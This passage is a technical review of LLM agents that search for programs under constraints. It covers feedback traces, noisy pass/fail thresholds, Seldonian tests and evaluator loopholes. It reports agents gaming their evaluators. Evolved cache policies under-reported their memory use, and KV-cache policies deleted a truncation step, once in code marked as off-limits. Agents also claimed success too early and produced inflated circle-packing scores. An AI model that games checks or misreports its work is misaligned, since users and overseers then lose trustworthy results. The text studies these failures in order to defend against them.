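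These reports can be wrong because the program that failed writes them. CHECKMATE corrects one obvious mistake, which is a program reporting that a training problem has no solution. All the training problems have solutions, so CHECKMATE uses the trace to tell the LLM that the fault is in the program.

Semmelrock and colleagues used the Failure Protocol and the lists of violated constraints only on the hardest of their three tasks, which is based on configuring products such as railway safety systems at Siemens. They ran the search four times, and the best program from each run solved between 82% and 89% of 79 test problems, compared with 65% for clingo. Together, the four programs solved every problem. On the other two tasks, the evolved programs solved every test problem even though the LLM received no lists of violated constraints from the verifier during training.

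So a search with detailed traces can work very well, but these results don't show how much the traces contributed. The researchers leave that question to future work. The results on the two easier tasks suggest that an LLM can sometimes manage with much less information.

### What happens without feedback

Three studies ran *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much it matters. Each study removed the feedback from a system with a fixed model and got worse results, but none removed only the failure traces.

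*Agentic Auto-Scheduling* (Merouani, Kara Bernou and Baghdadi, 2025) presents COMPILOT, which uses an LLM to speed up the loops in a program. The LLM proposes changes, such as splitting a loop into blocks or running it on several processors at once. A compiler then checks whether the changed program still computes the same result. If it does, COMPILOT runs the program and reports how much faster or slower it was. If it doesn't, the LLM receives only the message that the change "was not legal".

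With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, and 30 proposals per run, COMPILOT typically made programs 2.66 times as fast. Without feedback, it made them 2.01 times as fast. (The paper gives this gap as about 23%, but 2.66 is 32% more than 2.01.) With GPT-4o, the gap was about 40%. But removing feedback also hid the speeds of successful proposals, which may have helped the LLM more than the failures did.

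In *Dynamic Adaptation of the LLM Context for Generating Routines with Coupled Semantics* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026), one LLM writes candidates and a second reads the output of each run and writes specific comments on what went wrong, such as that circles 1 and 12 overlap, or that the program used an instruction that doesn't exist. The researchers compared versions with and without these comments on four tasks, running each version ten times with 300 evaluations per run. Higher scores are better on all four tasks.

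| Task | With feedback | Without feedback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a robot through mazes | 25.8 | 18.6 | −28% |
| Packing circles | 0.952 | 0.657 | −31% |
| Minimising a function | 1.511 | 1.330 | −12% |
| Planning power repairs and surgery together | 0.654 | 0.582 | −11% |

Removing the feedback hurt performance more than removing the system's structured summary of the problem. The feedback covered missed opportunities as well as broken constraints, so this ablation doesn't isolate the effect of failure traces either.

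The benefit was also largest early in the search. After 300 and 600 evaluations, the system was ahead of OpenEvolve on seven of eight tasks, but after 1,000, OpenEvolve was ahead on seven. Villuri and colleagues attribute this to the variety in OpenEvolve's population, which takes time to build up, whereas their system works on one current solution. OpenEvolve can also pass error output to its LLM, so the results don't compare text feedback with none. But they suggest that good feedback matters most when evaluations are slow or expensive and the agent can run only a few hundred.

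In the third study, *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents* (Zhou, Butler and colleagues, 2026), an agent reads chemistry papers and enters their synthesis procedures in a database, with no metric to optimise. It can add entries only by calling tools that check each one against formal rules. If a temperature has an invalid unit or a required field is empty, the tool returns an error with an explanation. The agent can then correct the entry or go back to the paper for the missing information.

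On 30 papers, removing this feedback made the extracted synthesis steps substantially less accurate, mainly by lowering *recall*, the share of the correct information that the system finds. Steps had missing or inconsistent numbers, and the agent split procedures into too many steps and used more placeholder values. The increase in placeholders without feedback is reassuring, because an error about an empty field might have pushed the agent to fill it with anything that would pass.

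Zhou and colleagues disabled both the messages and the code that ran the checks, so the agent could add invalid entries that the full system would have rejected. A version that rejected those entries without explanation would have shown how much the messages themselves helped.

### Raw traces, summaries and critiques

Two other studies compare different kinds of feedback. *MoMHa* (Mukherjee and Tanjim, 2026) improves *harnesses*, the code around an LLM that builds its prompts and processes its answers. A coding agent writes each new harness after reading files about earlier ones. In one experiment, the researchers varied what these files contained, using a single set of text-classification questions.

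| Feedback to the coding agent | Best accuracy during the search |
|---|---|
| Scores only | 41.0% |
| Scores and a written summary | 34.9% |
| Full traces | 57.0% |

A full trace records every call the harness made to an LLM. Mukherjee and Tanjim think the summaries did harm because they hid which call caused an error. With the full trace, the agent could find that call and correct it without rewriting the rest.

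The 16-point advantage of full traces over scores didn't hold when the researchers compared the two across 17 sets of tasks, testing the finished harnesses on up to 12 models. Average accuracy was 64.1% with full traces and 63.9% with a single score. Full traces were better on a mathematics benchmark (78.5% to 72.2%) but worse on a fact-checking one (73.6% to 84.2%). They did help the harnesses decide which unsafe requests to refuse, raising the average safety score from 0.754 to 0.781.

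MoMHa ranks harnesses by a weighted sum of accuracy, safety and cost, so even the agent that saw only scores had a graded signal to follow. Text might matter more under a success flag, where failed candidates have no useful score, but MoMHa doesn't test this.

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) compares automatic checks with criticism from an LLM. Its system takes the instruction files for coding agents in software projects and turns their rules, such as which commands to avoid and where new files belong, into executable checks. When the agent breaks a rule, the system returns the rule, the location of the problem and often a suggested fix. It blocks forbidden commands before they run.

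Sharma gave a coding agent based on GPT-5.2 the same 300 programming tasks under three conditions. The agent always had the instruction file. In the first condition, it got no further feedback. In the second, another LLM, Claude Opus 4.5, criticised its work, and in the third, ContextCov's checks did. Both kinds of feedback had a limit of five rounds. Sharma then judged the finished work using both the checks and the critic:

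| Feedback during the task | No violations, according to the checks | No violations, according to the critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 29.2% |
| LLM critic | 50.3% | 50.3% |
| Executable checks | 88.3% | 30.1% |

The main result is in the first column, where executable checks raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%. But the agent did best according to whichever judge had given it feedback. This shows that the agent can repair violations reported to it, though it is much weaker evidence that the agent follows the rules in general. The checks also flagged some violations wrongly. When people reviewed a sample of 384 that the checks had found in existing code, about 17% were not real.

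The 50.3% in the first column may also be unreliable. The two judges' results for the work done with the critic are identical, at 151 clean solutions out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations per solution, but their other results differ widely, so one set of numbers may be a copy of the other. The finding that criticism made compliance worse than no feedback is therefore less certain than the gain from executable checks.

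Separate tests measured whether the agent solved the programming tasks. It solved 57.3% with executable checks, 53.0% with no feedback and 52.3% with the critic. So following the rules more closely didn't make the agent worse at solving the tasks, and may have helped.

LLM-written feedback did harm in MoMHa's small experiment and possibly in ContextCov, but helped in the study by Villuri and colleagues. One possible reason for the difference is that their second LLM described specific details of the output, such as two overlapping circles, whereas ContextCov's critic gave its opinion of the code. A cautious user can give the agent the evaluator's measurements and error messages, and use an LLM's interpretation only as a supplement.

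### A hook that sends the agent back to work

A list of unmet requirements can also stop an agent from finishing too early. In *Ask, Don't Equip*, Oliaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) used such a list in KernelSeek, an agent that speeds up GPU kernels. These are the small programs that do most of the calculations in an AI model. Their evaluator compares each new kernel's output with the original's in many scenarios. A wrong result in any scenario sets the new kernel's score to zero, as a success flag would.

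The user writes the goal as a set of conditions on the evaluator's output, such as "at least as fast as the original in every scenario". A script called a *stop hook* runs whenever the agent tries to end its turn. If any conditions are unmet, the hook sends the agent back to work with a list of them. According to Oliaro and colleagues, this removes the most common failure of autonomous agents, declaring the work complete too soon.

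They draw two lessons about writing the goal. The first is to set a condition for each scenario rather than for the average, because an agent can meet a condition on the average by improving the scenarios it is good at. For example, a kernel that runs 1.6 times as fast in one scenario and 0.7 times as fast in another has a geometric mean of about 1.06, so it passes a test on the mean despite being much slower in the second scenario.

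The second lesson is to compute the verdict wherever possible. The one time their hook used a model for this, the model accepted a premature claim of success and a person had to overrule it.

The same study is evidence that more information doesn't always help. The researchers had earlier built an agent that got much more feedback in its prompts, including a diagnosis of what was slowing the kernel down, extracts from documentation and lessons from past attempts. It stopped improving at half the speed of FlashAttention-3, a widely used kernel written by experts. KernelSeek reached 1.13 times the speed of FlashAttention-3 on the same 26 test configurations.

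But KernelSeek had help from a person, who asked short questions when progress stalled or when the agent claimed to have reached a limit. The first agent ran without this help and had a more rigid structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the stop hook or the amount of feedback. Oliaro and colleagues credit the questions, and report that every large gain followed a question that directed the agent to a different part of the system or challenged a limit it had claimed.

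### Repairing the fault

ContextCov gives the clearest measurement of repair. The agent needed an average of 1.67 rounds of feedback from executable checks, after which 265 of its 300 solutions had no violations, compared with 201 without feedback. All the remaining violations were in the style or content of the code rather than in the commands, partly because ContextCov blocks forbidden commands whether or not the agent learns to avoid them.

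In COMPILOT, nearly 60% of the LLM's first proposals were illegal, meaning they would have changed the program's results. This share fell during the run and averaged 32.5% over 30 proposals. Merouani and colleagues suggest that the LLM learned from its failures, even though the feedback didn't include the reason a proposal was illegal.

However, the share of *invalid* proposals, which break COMPILOT's rules for describing a change, rose at first and then levelled off, even though the messages about these failures explained the reason. Merouani and colleagues suggest that the LLM may have been trying more complicated combinations by then. Overall, only 36.1% of proposals could run. On three of the hardest programs, the figure was below 5%, and COMPILOT barely made them faster.

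In one of COMPILOT's dialogues, a proposal that combined two changes failed, and the LLM then decided to try one of them alone. This is a sensible way to find the cause of a failure, but COMPILOT's instructions had recommended it, so the LLM may not have come up with it on its own.

### Repeating an error or breaking something else

Some agents repeat the same mistake. In ContextCov, 28% of tasks used all five rounds of feedback when it came from the LLM critic, compared with 10% when it came from executable checks. Sharma describes cases where the agent repeatedly failed to resolve the same complaint. A vague or mistaken complaint might cause this, since no edit would resolve it.

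Before running a harness, MoMHa checks the code for banned functions. If it finds one, it logs the rejection and moves on without reporting it to the model that wrote the harness. When Mukherjee and Tanjim used GPT-5.4 to write the harnesses, the model kept using the banned function `getattr` on two of three tasks, and the search ended with only the starting harness. A message naming the function would probably have fixed this.

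Repetition also appears in evolutionary searches that use coding agents. Oliaro and colleagues cite a finding by Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) that about 30% of the lines such agents add are identical to lines they deleted earlier. Not all of this repetition is a mistake, because an agent may restore a line after an experiment fails. Oliaro and colleagues also describe AVO, an agent that needed a supervisor to break it out of cycles of failing edits.

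A repair can also break something that worked. In Sharma's experiment, the agent with the LLM critic solved 23 tasks that the agent without feedback had missed, but missed 25 that it had solved. The agent with executable checks gained 22 and lost 9. Some of these changes are due to chance, since an LLM can give different answers to the same task. The losses were concentrated in pylint, the project with the most checks, where the number of tasks solved fell from three of six to zero when the agent had to satisfy the checks. Six tasks are too few to show that the checks caused this, but a user with many constraints has reason to check for similar losses.

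Rerunning every check after each repair would catch such damage, and an agent that has saved its best feasible program can then return to it.

### Giving up

Merouani and colleagues observed that the LLM often tried to end the search early, either after a large improvement or after several failures in a row. To measure how much stopping early hurt the results, they let it stop at its first attempt to quit, its second, and so on. Its results matched those of the full 30 proposals only after it had tried to quit more than five times, and continuing past that point brought little benefit.

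This supports the idea behind KernelSeek's stop hook, but COMPILOT also shows a risk. In 2% of cases, the LLM kept trying to end the search until the exchange reached its length limit. A hook could use up a budget in the same way if its goal is impossible, for example if no controller can keep its error rate below 3%. The hook therefore needs a maximum number of attempts or a spending limit, after which the agent reports which conditions it couldn't meet.

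### Wide margins and narrow ones

An agent might also respond to a failure by retreating far from the limit or by stopping just inside it. These experiments didn't measure either response. Most of their constraints have no margin to measure because they are pass/fail, such as whether a loop change is legal or a command is allowed.

An agent is most likely to retreat far from the threshold when the trace doesn't give the size of the violation. If it knows only that its controller lost too many blocks, it can't tell whether a small correction is enough, so a large one is safer. If it then stops, it leaves some performance unused. On the smooth curve used earlier to explain how a threshold reduces efficiency, the best efficiency is 3.60 at an error rate of 10% and 3.40 at 5%, so retreating to 5% would lower efficiency by about 6%.

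A longer search should have the opposite effect. A success flag doesn't reward controllers for staying well below the 10% error limit, so if efficiency rises with the error rate, the highest-ranked controllers will tend to be close to that limit. An agent that can see the exact error rate can approach the limit in a few steps.

The two winning controllers in the AI Telco Engineer experiment both include a safety margin in their estimate of the signal. Without a record of earlier attempts, we can't tell whether the agents added these margins after a failure or from the start. An evaluator could settle this by saving the error rate of every submission in order. The user could then see how far each agent's error rate moved after a failure, and whether it later returned towards the limit.

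## Setting the threshold when measurements are noisy

A controller close to the 10% error limit can pass or fail by luck. In link adaptation, the evaluator randomly determines whether each block arrives, so the error rate it measures on a trajectory differs a little from the controller's *true rate*, the average over infinitely many repeats of that trajectory. The success flag is therefore a statistical test, which can give a *false pass* to a controller whose true rate is over the limit or a *false failure* to one whose true rate is within it.

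### Fifty chances to fail

The evaluator runs 50 trajectories of 3,000 blocks and allows at most 300 lost blocks on each. If each block is lost independently with probability p, the number of lost blocks on one trajectory follows a binomial distribution with mean 3,000p and standard deviation √(3,000p(1 − p)).

At a true rate of 9%, the mean is 270 and the standard deviation is about 16, so the limit of 300 is nearly two standard deviations above the mean. The controller stays within the limit on about 97% of trajectories, but it has to do so on all 50, and the probability of that is only about 0.25 (0.973^50).

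| True error rate | Passes one trajectory | Passes all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8.0% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 8.5% | 99.8% | 91% |
| 9.0% | 97% | 25% |
| 9.5% | 83% | 0.01% |
| 10.0% | 52% | practically never |

All five controllers meet the 10% limit, but the evaluator nearly always rejects the last two. To pass 95% of the time, a controller needs a true rate of about 8.4%, so the rule imposes an unstated margin of about 1.6 percentage points.

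False passes are rare here if the controller's true rate is the same on every trajectory, but they are more likely if it exceeds the limit on only one. For example, a controller with a true rate of 8% on 49 trajectories and 10.5% on the other passes about 19% of the time.

This calculation simplifies the real task, in which the chance of losing a block changes with the signal and the controller reacts to its losses. Aït Aoudia and colleagues report those losses to the controller in batches of five slots. A controller that becomes more cautious after a loss partly offsets bad luck, so its error rate probably varies less than the binomial formula predicts. But some trajectories are harder than others, and the verdict depends on the worst few.

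The two winning controllers and the tuned baseline each passed all 50 new trajectories in the final test. With a constant true error rate of 9%, each would have had only a one-in-four chance of passing them all. Most likely, they had a real margin below the threshold, or their error rates varied less than the formula assumes.

### A limit on the average

A limit on the overall error rate needs far less margin, because it pools all 150,000 blocks and most of the random variation averages out. A controller with a true error rate of about 9.9% passes such a test roughly 95% of the time.

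The drawback is that good scenarios can hide bad ones, as with average speed in KernelSeek. A controller that loses 5% of its blocks on 40 trajectories and 28% on the other ten passes with an average loss of 9.6%.

An evaluator can also allow a few failures. If it accepts any controller that meets the limit on at least 48 of the 50 trajectories, the controller with a true rate of 9% passes about 84% of the time instead of 25%. But two trajectories can then be arbitrarily bad unless the evaluator also sets a looser limit, such as 15%, that every trajectory has to meet.

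### Repeated tries

An agent submits many candidates, and each infeasible one is another chance for a false pass. If each infeasible candidate has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. With 100, it is over 99%.

Ranking by spectral efficiency makes this worse, because infeasible controllers often score higher by accepting more losses. One false pass among a hundred feasible controllers can therefore rank first. An agent can get a false pass by accident if it reruns the evaluator on the same controller. The controller that passes 19% of the time has a 58% chance of passing at least once in four runs.

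A candidate that passes also looks better than it is, on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) works this out for a system that keeps a change whenever its measured score goes up. A change that really lowers the score by one standard error, the typical size of the measurement noise, still looks like an improvement about 16% of the time, and when it does, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average. Likewise, a controller that is one standard error over a limit passes about 16% of the time, and when it does, it appears to be under the limit by about half a standard error on average.

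Hu and Tang measured the effect in searches where language models with fixed weights rewrote their own instructions. The search scored each new instruction on the same small set of test questions. The researchers also scored the final instruction on 600 other questions. The search score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high with 16 questions in the search set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

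Even a short search can produce such a gap. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), Claude agents worked on software for data from Quran recitations, trying to minimise an error score. The experimenters told them that a hidden test set existed and that memorising examples wouldn't help. After 7 to 12 experiments per run, the error on the hidden set was still 1.6 to 2 times the error the agents had optimised. Some of that gap may come from rules that fitted particular examples rather than from random noise.

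### Fixed random seeds

An evaluator can make its verdicts repeatable by fixing its random seed, the number that determines its random draws. An agent then gains nothing by resubmitting the same controller, and the evaluator satisfies Google Cloud's rule that a candidate must always get the same score. Comparisons are also fairer because every controller faces the same random draws.

But luck still affects the result, and the search can adapt to it. Suppose an agent changes a safety offset from 0.95 to 0.96 decibels. The controller now chooses different settings in some slots and so loses different blocks, which makes the edit partly like a new random draw. The agent keeps the edits that happen to suit the seed. It doesn't need to know the seed, because the verdicts are enough to guide it.

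A sensible arrangement is to use fixed seeds for the search and different ones for the final choice. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) does the equivalent with data. Its agents compete in machine-learning contests. Earlier agents of this kind had seemed to overfit, because their validation scores diverged further from their test scores the longer they searched. This happened partly because lucky data splits and seeds let worse solutions survive.

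Their system, AIRA2, splits the labelled data once and uses the same split for every candidate. The agents train on 80%, the search ranks candidates on another 10% whose labels the agents can't see, and the final choice uses the last 10%. With this protocol, results kept improving between 24 and 72 hours. The researchers conclude that noise in the evaluation, rather than memorised data, had caused the earlier decline. The drawback is that the agents can't train on a fifth of the data.

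*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise treats a small gap as normal in machine-learning research, although repeated queries to one validation set could in principle make it large. How much a search overfits probably depends on how noisy the evaluator is. Luck affects the score on a 16-question test far more than the score on a large validation set.

### AlphaEvolve and the Gemini probes

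Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) had this problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, and these were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from a simple probe design and tried about 2,500 variants. The noise was in the primary metric, a weighted error on validation data, rather than in a constraint.

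The search closed about half of the gap in test error between the starting design and a perfect probe. But the evolved designs improved less on the test data than expected from their search scores. Kramár and colleagues believe that a large early drop in the search error came from "climbing randomness". Training a probe starts from random numbers set by a seed, so a design could rank highly because its seed happened to do well on the chosen score.

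Noise may not explain the whole gap, because the researchers deliberately chose test data that differed from the validation data.

They reduced the noise by training each design with several seeds inside the evaluator, which multiplies the computing needed for every evaluation. To decide whether the extra computing was worthwhile, they simulated a simplified search with made-up distributions for the real improvements and the noise. They recommend starting with a small run, checking measurements that AlphaEvolve isn't optimising, and fixing the evaluator before a larger run.

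A lucky seed can make a design look better than it is. In a separate test, the researchers trained each of their own designs with 100 seeds and picked the seed with the lowest validation error. On average, the chosen seed's test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than the median seed's, but for one design it was slightly higher.

### Stricter limits and longer tests

The simplest protection against false passes is a stricter limit during the search. A confidence bound is a principled way to choose that limit. The evaluator passes a trajectory only if a controller with a true loss rate of 10% would do that well by luck at most 5% of the time. With 3,000 blocks, the limit is 272 losses, or about 9.1%.

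The controller with a true error rate of 10.5% on one trajectory and 8% on the rest now passes about 0.2% of the time instead of 19%. But good controllers also need more margin to pass. The last column of the table below uses the smooth efficiency curve from the discussion of Lagrange multipliers, on which the best efficiency at exactly 10% errors is 3.60.

| Rule | True rate needed to pass 95% of the time | Best efficiency at that rate |
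|---|---|---|
| At most 10% over all blocks | 9.9% | 3.60 |
| At most 10% on every trajectory | 8.4% | 3.56 |
| At most 272 losses on every trajectory | 7.6% | 3.53 |

On this curve, even the strictest rule reduces efficiency by only about 2%, which many users would accept. The loss would be greater where efficiency rises steeply near the limit.

The limit needs a further correction when an agent submits several candidates. To keep the total chance of a false pass below 5% over 20 candidates, the evaluator can allow each candidate only a 0.25% chance, which lowers the limit from 272 losses to 254. The limit would have to be much lower still for an agent that submits thousands.

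Longer tests reduce both kinds of error. Using four times as many blocks per trajectory halves the random variation in the measured rate, and the controller with a true rate of 9% then passes all 50 trajectories over 99% of the time. Each evaluation also takes about four times as long. An evaluator can save some of that time by running the long test only on candidates whose first result is close to the limit.

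Stricter rules for accepting changes during a search don't necessarily improve the final result. Hu and Tang compared the simple rule of keeping any measured improvement with several stricter ones, including statistical tests and a requirement that a change win on each half of the questions separately. None of the stricter rules beat the simple one over whole runs. One possible reason is that later candidates have to beat any lucky score already accepted, which makes the simple rule stricter as the search goes on. The experiments had no constraint to enforce, so a stricter limit could still help prevent false passes.

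### Fresh data for the winner

A user can also let some infeasible candidates pass during the search, then retest only the winner on new data. If an infeasible candidate has a 5% chance of passing a single retest, that chance doesn't grow with the number of candidates the agent tried, as long as the search never used the new data.

Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions were enough to remove the average bias from a search's reported gain, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. For a constraint, the retest also needs to be long enough. If it gives the controller with a true rate of 9% the same 25% chance of passing as the first test, that controller will still pass both about 6% of the time.

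If the winner fails and the user moves on to the runner-up, each further candidate tested on the same data adds another chance of a false pass. Across five infeasible candidates, the chance of at least one false pass is 23%. To reduce this risk, the user can collect new data for each candidate or set a stricter limit for all five.

*SNPL* (2025) points out that both standard remedies, testing on separate data and correcting for multiple tests, work poorly when the data is very noisy and there are many candidates. With separate data, the candidate that looked safe in the search often fails the final test, leaving the user with a valid test result but no solution.

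### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built a general method around such a final test. They call an algorithm *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a(D) is the solution that the algorithm returns, and g measures undesirable behaviour. A solution breaks the constraint if its value of g is positive. The user chooses g and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the algorithm returns a solution that breaks the constraint. With δ = 0.05, this may happen at most 5% of the time.

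A simple version divides the data into two parts. It uses the first part to search for one promising candidate and the second for a *safety test*, which calculates an upper confidence bound on g:

average + t × s/√m,

where m is the number of measurements, s is their standard deviation, and t comes from a standard statistical table and depends on δ and m. If the bound is at or below zero, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

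Suppose a controller has an average error rate of 9% over the test trajectories, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between them. With 50 trajectories and δ = 0.05, the upper bound is about 9.7%, so the controller passes a 10% limit. With only ten trajectories, the bound is 10.7% and the algorithm finds no solution, although the measured average is the same. (This tests the average over trajectories, so it can still hide a bad one.)

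According to UMass' *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm*, any search method can supply the candidate, as long as it doesn't use the safety data. An LLM agent with a success flag could therefore be used. The tutorial recommends predicting the result of the safety test during the search, and doubling the confidence term in that prediction, because a search tends to overestimate its candidate's chance of passing. In the example with 50 trajectories, the search would aim for an average of at most about 8.6%, while the final test accepts up to 9.3%.

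Thomas and colleagues tested a Seldonian algorithm on simulated treatment for type 1 diabetes, where the algorithm adjusts insulin doses using data from the current treatment. A standard algorithm with a penalty for low blood sugar often proposed treatments that made low blood sugar more common, while the Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials. It kept the current treatment until it had enough evidence to change it, and could find a better one with one to five months of data.

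A heavier penalty wouldn't have solved this, because no weight can penalise a violation that the measurement misses. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, shows that with little data, a solution can appear to have no violation and still have a large one on new data. An ordinary success flag can miss such a violation too, because it compares the measured value with the limit and ignores how uncertain that value is.

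"No solution found" is useful only if the user has something to fall back on, such as the current treatment or an existing controller. It also doesn't mean no solution exists. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the method to training language models, notes that the algorithm may have too little data to be confident.

The 5% limit applies to all runs, including those that return nothing, so the chance that a returned solution is infeasible can be much higher. Suppose that in 100 runs, the search proposes an infeasible candidate 90 times and a feasible one 10 times. If the safety test passes 5% of the infeasible candidates and half of the feasible ones, it returns about 4.5 infeasible solutions and 5 feasible ones. The guarantee holds, but nearly half of the returned solutions break the constraint. The final test therefore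 can't replace a good search.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) measures how many correct answers such caution can lose. Chen and Li trained a model to solve mathematics problems, froze it, and then used separate problems to choose a cutoff for submitting its answers. This method limits the expected share of wrong submissions, as long as new problems resemble the ones used to set the cutoff. On one hard test set, wrong submissions fell from 30.3% of problems to 5.8%, but correct ones also fell, from about 29% to 17%. The user could change this balance by moving the cutoff, without retraining the model.

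## Requirements the flag fails to check

Stricter limits and fresh data protect against false passes caused by noise. They don't help with a requirement that the evaluator never measures, because breaking it never makes a candidate fail, even in the final test.

Suppose an evaluator for sorting routines checks only that the output is in order. A routine that returns an empty list passes, because an empty list has nothing out of order, and it runs faster than any routine that sorts the records. The user also wanted every record in the output, but the evaluator doesn't check for that.

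The *intended feasible set* contains the candidates that meet all the user's requirements, and the *enforced feasible set* contains those that the evaluator passes. Call them I and E. The user wants the best candidate in I, but the search looks for the best one in E. If E contains all of I and some other candidates too, then

max f(x) over E ≥ max f(x) over I.

A missing check can raise the best available score but never lower it. Whenever the score rises for this reason, the top candidate is one the user would reject. That candidate is likely to become a parent, so later candidates tend to inherit its fault.

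Some missing checks do less harm. A sorting routine with unreadable code may pass, but being unreadable doesn't make it faster, so unreadable code gains no advantage in the ranking.

### A cache policy that reports its own memory use

A cache is a small, fast store for data that a program may need again soon. When it is full, an eviction policy chooses which object to remove. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write such policies for a cache simulator. Their first attempt was an evolutionary loop of fifty iterations. The evaluator ran each policy on ten recordings of storage traffic and measured how often the cache lacked the requested data.

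A policy can keep notes on each object, such as how often a program has used it. Each policy has to report how many bytes these notes take up per object, and the simulator counts those bytes against the cache's capacity. The evaluator relied on this report and never measured the memory. Some policies reported 16 bytes per object while using up to 40.

Suppose a cache has 1,000,000 bytes, and each object takes 100 bytes of data plus 40 bytes of metadata. About 7,100 objects fit. If the policy reports only 16 bytes of metadata per object, the simulator admits about 8,600 objects, or 21% more, and the policy's score improves even though its decisions are no better. With 4,000 bytes of data per object, the same false report admits only 0.6% more objects.

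According to the evaluator, the evolved policies did 3% to 5.1% better than a baseline that removes the oldest object. Dwivedula and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the false reports, but it isn't clear how much. After correcting the reports by hand, they put the best policy's improvement at 1.2% to 13.66%.

The paper also gives two accounts of how common the problem was. According to the main text, it affected several policies, including the best one, but according to the appendix, it affected all fifty. If all fifty were affected, the LLM made the same mistake every time and there was no correct policy to rank first. If only several were, their false reports may have helped them rank highest.

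In a second attempt, the researchers used Claude Code, an agent that could explore the simulator's code. Its policies didn't under-report their memory, but several, including the best, overwrote a field that policies are only allowed to read. The second-best policy also had a bug that released the same memory twice, which can crash a program. This bug didn't raise the policy's score. The evaluator missed it because it tested only one of the two ways the simulator can remove objects.

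### A compression policy that compressed nothing

When an LLM processes a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a *KV cache*, which can take up more memory than the model itself. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve to search for policies that discard most of this cache without making the model's answers much worse. The primary metric was the model's score on RULER, a test of how well it uses long prompts. The constraint was a limit on the number of tokens a policy could keep.

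Two runs produced policies that scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 for the full cache. The researchers found this suspicious, so they checked which tokens the policies kept and saw that both kept all of them. An edit had removed the step that cuts the ranked list of tokens down to the permitted number, and the evaluator didn't check the length of the list.

With that step restored and 88% of the cache discarded, the two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best genuine policy in the study scored 84.6, so policies that compressed nothing would have beaten it by 11 points.

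The same thing happened in a longer run, although the step was now in a part of the program that the LLM was not supposed to edit. Markers in the code showed which part it could change, but OpenEvolve didn't reject edits to the rest, and its standard prompt didn't mention the markers. At iteration 1,264, an edit removed the step and the score rose to 95.6. This program replaced a genuine policy from iteration 1,073, which had scored 90.7, as the best so far. The researchers report the genuine policy as the run's real result.

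According to Poudel and colleagues, the LLM's prompt contained earlier programs and instructions for editing them, but not the evaluator's code. A chance edit may therefore have been enough to produce a program that exploited the missing check, and the ranking then favoured that program.

### Precautions tested against the two cases

Four precautions follow from these failures. The table shows which would have stopped each one.

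| Precaution | False memory reports | Missing cut in editable code | Missing cut in locked code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator measures every constrained quantity itself | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The evaluator checks the size and form of the output | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent can't edit the evaluator or other locked code | No | No | Yes |
| Someone inspects the winner | Only after the run | Only after the run | Only after the run |

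Measuring the constrained quantity would have stopped all three. The AI Telco Engineer's evaluator already does this for link adaptation by running the controller and counting the lost blocks itself. But measurement wouldn't have exposed the memory bug in the second-best cache policy. Exposing that bug required testing the other way to remove objects.

Poudel and colleagues' evaluator now requires a policy to keep exactly the permitted number of tokens, with no duplicates and none from outside the prompt. It records any violation as invalid output rather than low quality, so a policy that keeps everything gets no score, as with a success flag. Policies that keep tokens in chunks of 20 can't always match the permitted number, so their rule doesn't fix the total. As the paper states it, that rule alone could still admit a policy that keeps every chunk. An upper limit of the permitted number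 plus one chunk would prevent this.

The first two KV cache policies exploited a missing check without editing the evaluator, so Aït Aoudia and colleagues go too far when they write that agents can't game the metric because they can't edit the evaluator. Software also has to enforce the ban on edits. Poudel and colleagues estimate that about ten lines of code would make OpenEvolve reject changes outside the markers.

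Dwivedula and colleagues went further and stopped the LLM from writing the risky parts of the program. In their final system, it writes only the decision function, in a restricted language that rules out memory errors, while trusted code maintains the records on each object. Such restrictions can be too tight. In one test, a simple policy picked eight objects and the LLM's code could only choose which of them to remove. The best result improved on the baseline by 0.05% to 7.76%, almost the same as the simple policy alone, which improved on it by 0.04% to 7.53%.

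#### Inspecting candidates during the search

People discovered the problems in both studies by inspecting the results, but by then the invalid candidates had already influenced the search. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a second agent review every candidate after evaluation and remove any that seemed to exploit the evaluator, so they couldn't become parents.

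The task was to pack 26 circles into a square. The reviewer flagged 7.8% of candidates from GPT-5.2-Codex in one configuration and 16.6% in another, but none from the weaker GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Without a reviewer, GPT-5.2-Codex's highest score was over ten billion, whereas the best genuine packings score about 2.636.

A simple upper limit on the score worked about as well as the reviewer. The circles must fit inside a unit square without overlapping, so their total area is at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so 26 circles can't score more than √(26/π), or about 2.88. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 from the runs without a reviewer, the best remaining packing scored 2.63599, the same as the best result with a reviewer. With the weaker model, the runs with a reviewer did slightly worse, possibly because the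 reviews used up part of the budget. Each configuration had only two runs, so small differences may be due to chance.

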